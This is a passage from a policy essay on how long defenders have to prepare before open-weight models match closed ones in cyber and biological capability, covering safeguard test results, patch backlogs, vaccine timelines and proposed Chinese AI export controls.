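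Open models matter most to defenders whom closed developers haven't vetted. The Hacker News describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt. They blocked 46 for users approved only for defensive work and none for users approved to test systems by attacking them. A small company without approval couldn't do this testing with Opus 5.5, but it could do some of it with GLM-5.3 the day the weights came out.

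Many defenders first get the capability on the day the preparation window ends. Until then, they benefit only from the fixes Glasswing's partners ship to them. This is a reason to widen vetted access early, as Anthropic did in October when it opened its programme to more security teams.

A Lawfare article argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans, because attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors will ultimately fail, and should put their effort into securing government and private systems. The advice to harden systems is sound, but hardening takes a long time at the pace of the open-source fixes. A safeguard that delays attackers by five months therefore gives defenders more time to do what the article recommends.

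### Why the same months buy less in biology

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and the preparation window illustrates why. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing and then reach people one at a time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed far faster than any before them, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation.

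Other biological defences are slow to set up for different reasons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't, so screening needs agreement across many companies and countries. Early detection, for example by testing wastewater for new viruses, needs laboratories and staff in many places before an outbreak starts.

Open models seem to be roughly four to six months behind closed models in biology, which gives defenders little of the time they need. If a defence takes two years to build and the lag is five months, defenders would have to start 19 months before the closed model appears in order to have it ready when an open model catches up. They can start that early because better vaccines, screening and detection also protect against natural outbreaks and don't depend on knowing what a particular model can do.

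### What could lengthen or shorten the window

Developers of open models can give defenders more time by holding back weights, as Z.AI did. A delay is most useful if it is long enough for defenders to fix something and the hosted version is hard to misuse in the meantime. Z.AI's two weeks left little time for fixes. But a developer that waits three months risks a competitor publishing an equally good model first, in which case the delay protects nobody.

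China's government could impose longer delays. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect GLM-5.3. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

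The effect on defenders depends on what "simplified" means in practice. If officials test each powerful model for a month before its weights are released, defenders get another month, but if the developer only fills in a form, they get no extra time. Since the best open models are Chinese, even a modest review could matter more than any rule that covers only American developers, though it wouldn't affect models from developers it doesn't cover.

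Faster progress at the closed labs could lengthen the lag if open developers can't keep up, or shorten it if open models stay the same distance behind in ability. Maintainers still need about two weeks for a serious fix, and hospitals still need to schedule their updates. Each new closed model will also find flaws that the last one missed, adding to a backlog that already exceeded 4,000 in November.

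AI could also speed up the fixing. The customers who patched 100 flaws a day with Opus 4.7 worked far faster than the open-source volunteers. But The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new weaknesses, so someone still has to check them. If that checking stays as slow as it was in 2026, defenders will gain more from a longer lag than from a model that finds even more flaws.
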